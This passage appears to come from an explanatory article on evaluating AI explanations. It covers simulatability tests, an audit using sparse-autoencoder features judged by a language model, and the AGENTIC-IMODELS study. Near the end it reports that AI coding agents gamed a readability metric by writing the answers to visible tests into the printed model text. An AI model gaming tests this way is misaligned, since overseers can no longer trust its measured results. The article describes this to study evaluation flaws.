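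A language model can also pass the test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the output of text classifiers that, for example, sorted biographies by profession. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Language models that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, and adding explanations changed little. For one set of medical professions, an explanation that gave only words counting against "dentist", such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", did exactly as well as one that linked dentists with "teeth".

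Hiding the category names, so that the reader has to learn what "Class 0" means, creates another problem: an explanation can help just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that revealed only the predicted category's name, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a fake in any test of this kind. People also bring prior knowledge to these tasks, which is why some of the earlier experiments used aliens or coded feature names.

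Whether an explanation helps or hurts can depend on the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's unusual behavior and mistakes on five language models of different strengths. The model's own explanations did not help any of the five predict its behavior. After researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. This result does not show which of the five readers a person would resemble.

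### An audit with simulated auditors

The best-known figures on a tool that looks inside a language model also come from simulated readers. In 2025, Hullman and colleagues demonstrated their decision-theory framework with an auditing task. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. An auditor saw a prompt and one model's response, and had to decide which model had produced it.

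The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers also call these patterns features, though they are not inputs. The five types of explanation showed the auditor one to five of the most important patterns, each with a short description. The table shows how much each type changed the auditors' accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

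| Patterns shown | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

By the framework's estimate, three patterns gave an ideal auditor nearly all the information available. The actual auditors kept improving up to five patterns but still performed far below what was possible. Hullman and colleagues suggest training as a remedy.

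However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made every auditing decision, and it had also written the descriptions of the patterns. The gap between the ideal and the actual result therefore shows how poorly Qwen3-14B used the information. A human auditor might use it better, or might be overwhelmed by five descriptions.

### Simple models written for AI readers

Some researchers now treat language models as the intended readers. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had AI coding agents repeatedly rewrite a program that fits a model to a table of data and prints the model as text, trying to improve both the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and a readability score. For the score, the language model GPT-4o read the text and answered questions about the fitted model, such as what it predicts for a given input or which input gives a certain output. The researchers wrote 200 such tests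 and kept 157 hidden from the agents.

The agents found models that did well on both measures. TabPFN, one of the strongest black-box models for tabular data, passed 17% of the hidden tests. An evolved model called HingeEBM was nearly as accurate and passed 71%, slightly more than ordinary linear regression, which was far less accurate. Four AI data analysis systems scored 8% to 73% higher on 13 analysis tasks when they could use the evolved models, and the weakest systems gained the most. GPT-4o graded the analyses by comparing them with experts' work.

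A few evolved models only appeared readable. They scored well on the tests the agents could see and badly on the hidden ones, because the agents had written the answers into the printed text. HingeEBM has a less obvious problem. It prints a simplified equation but makes its predictions with a more exact formula, so its text is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a built-in one, and a reader who follows it perfectly can still get the model's output wrong.

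Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and leave user studies to future work. There are reasons to expect people's results to differ. A language model can work through a long printed sum without losing its place, while people struggled with the apartment model's eight visible coefficients. Most of the tests also measure simulation, not error detection, and better simulation did not come with better error detection in the apartment experiments. The evolved models are short enough to give to people, so researchers could run the apartment-price experiment with HingeEBM's printed equation in place of the two-feature formula.
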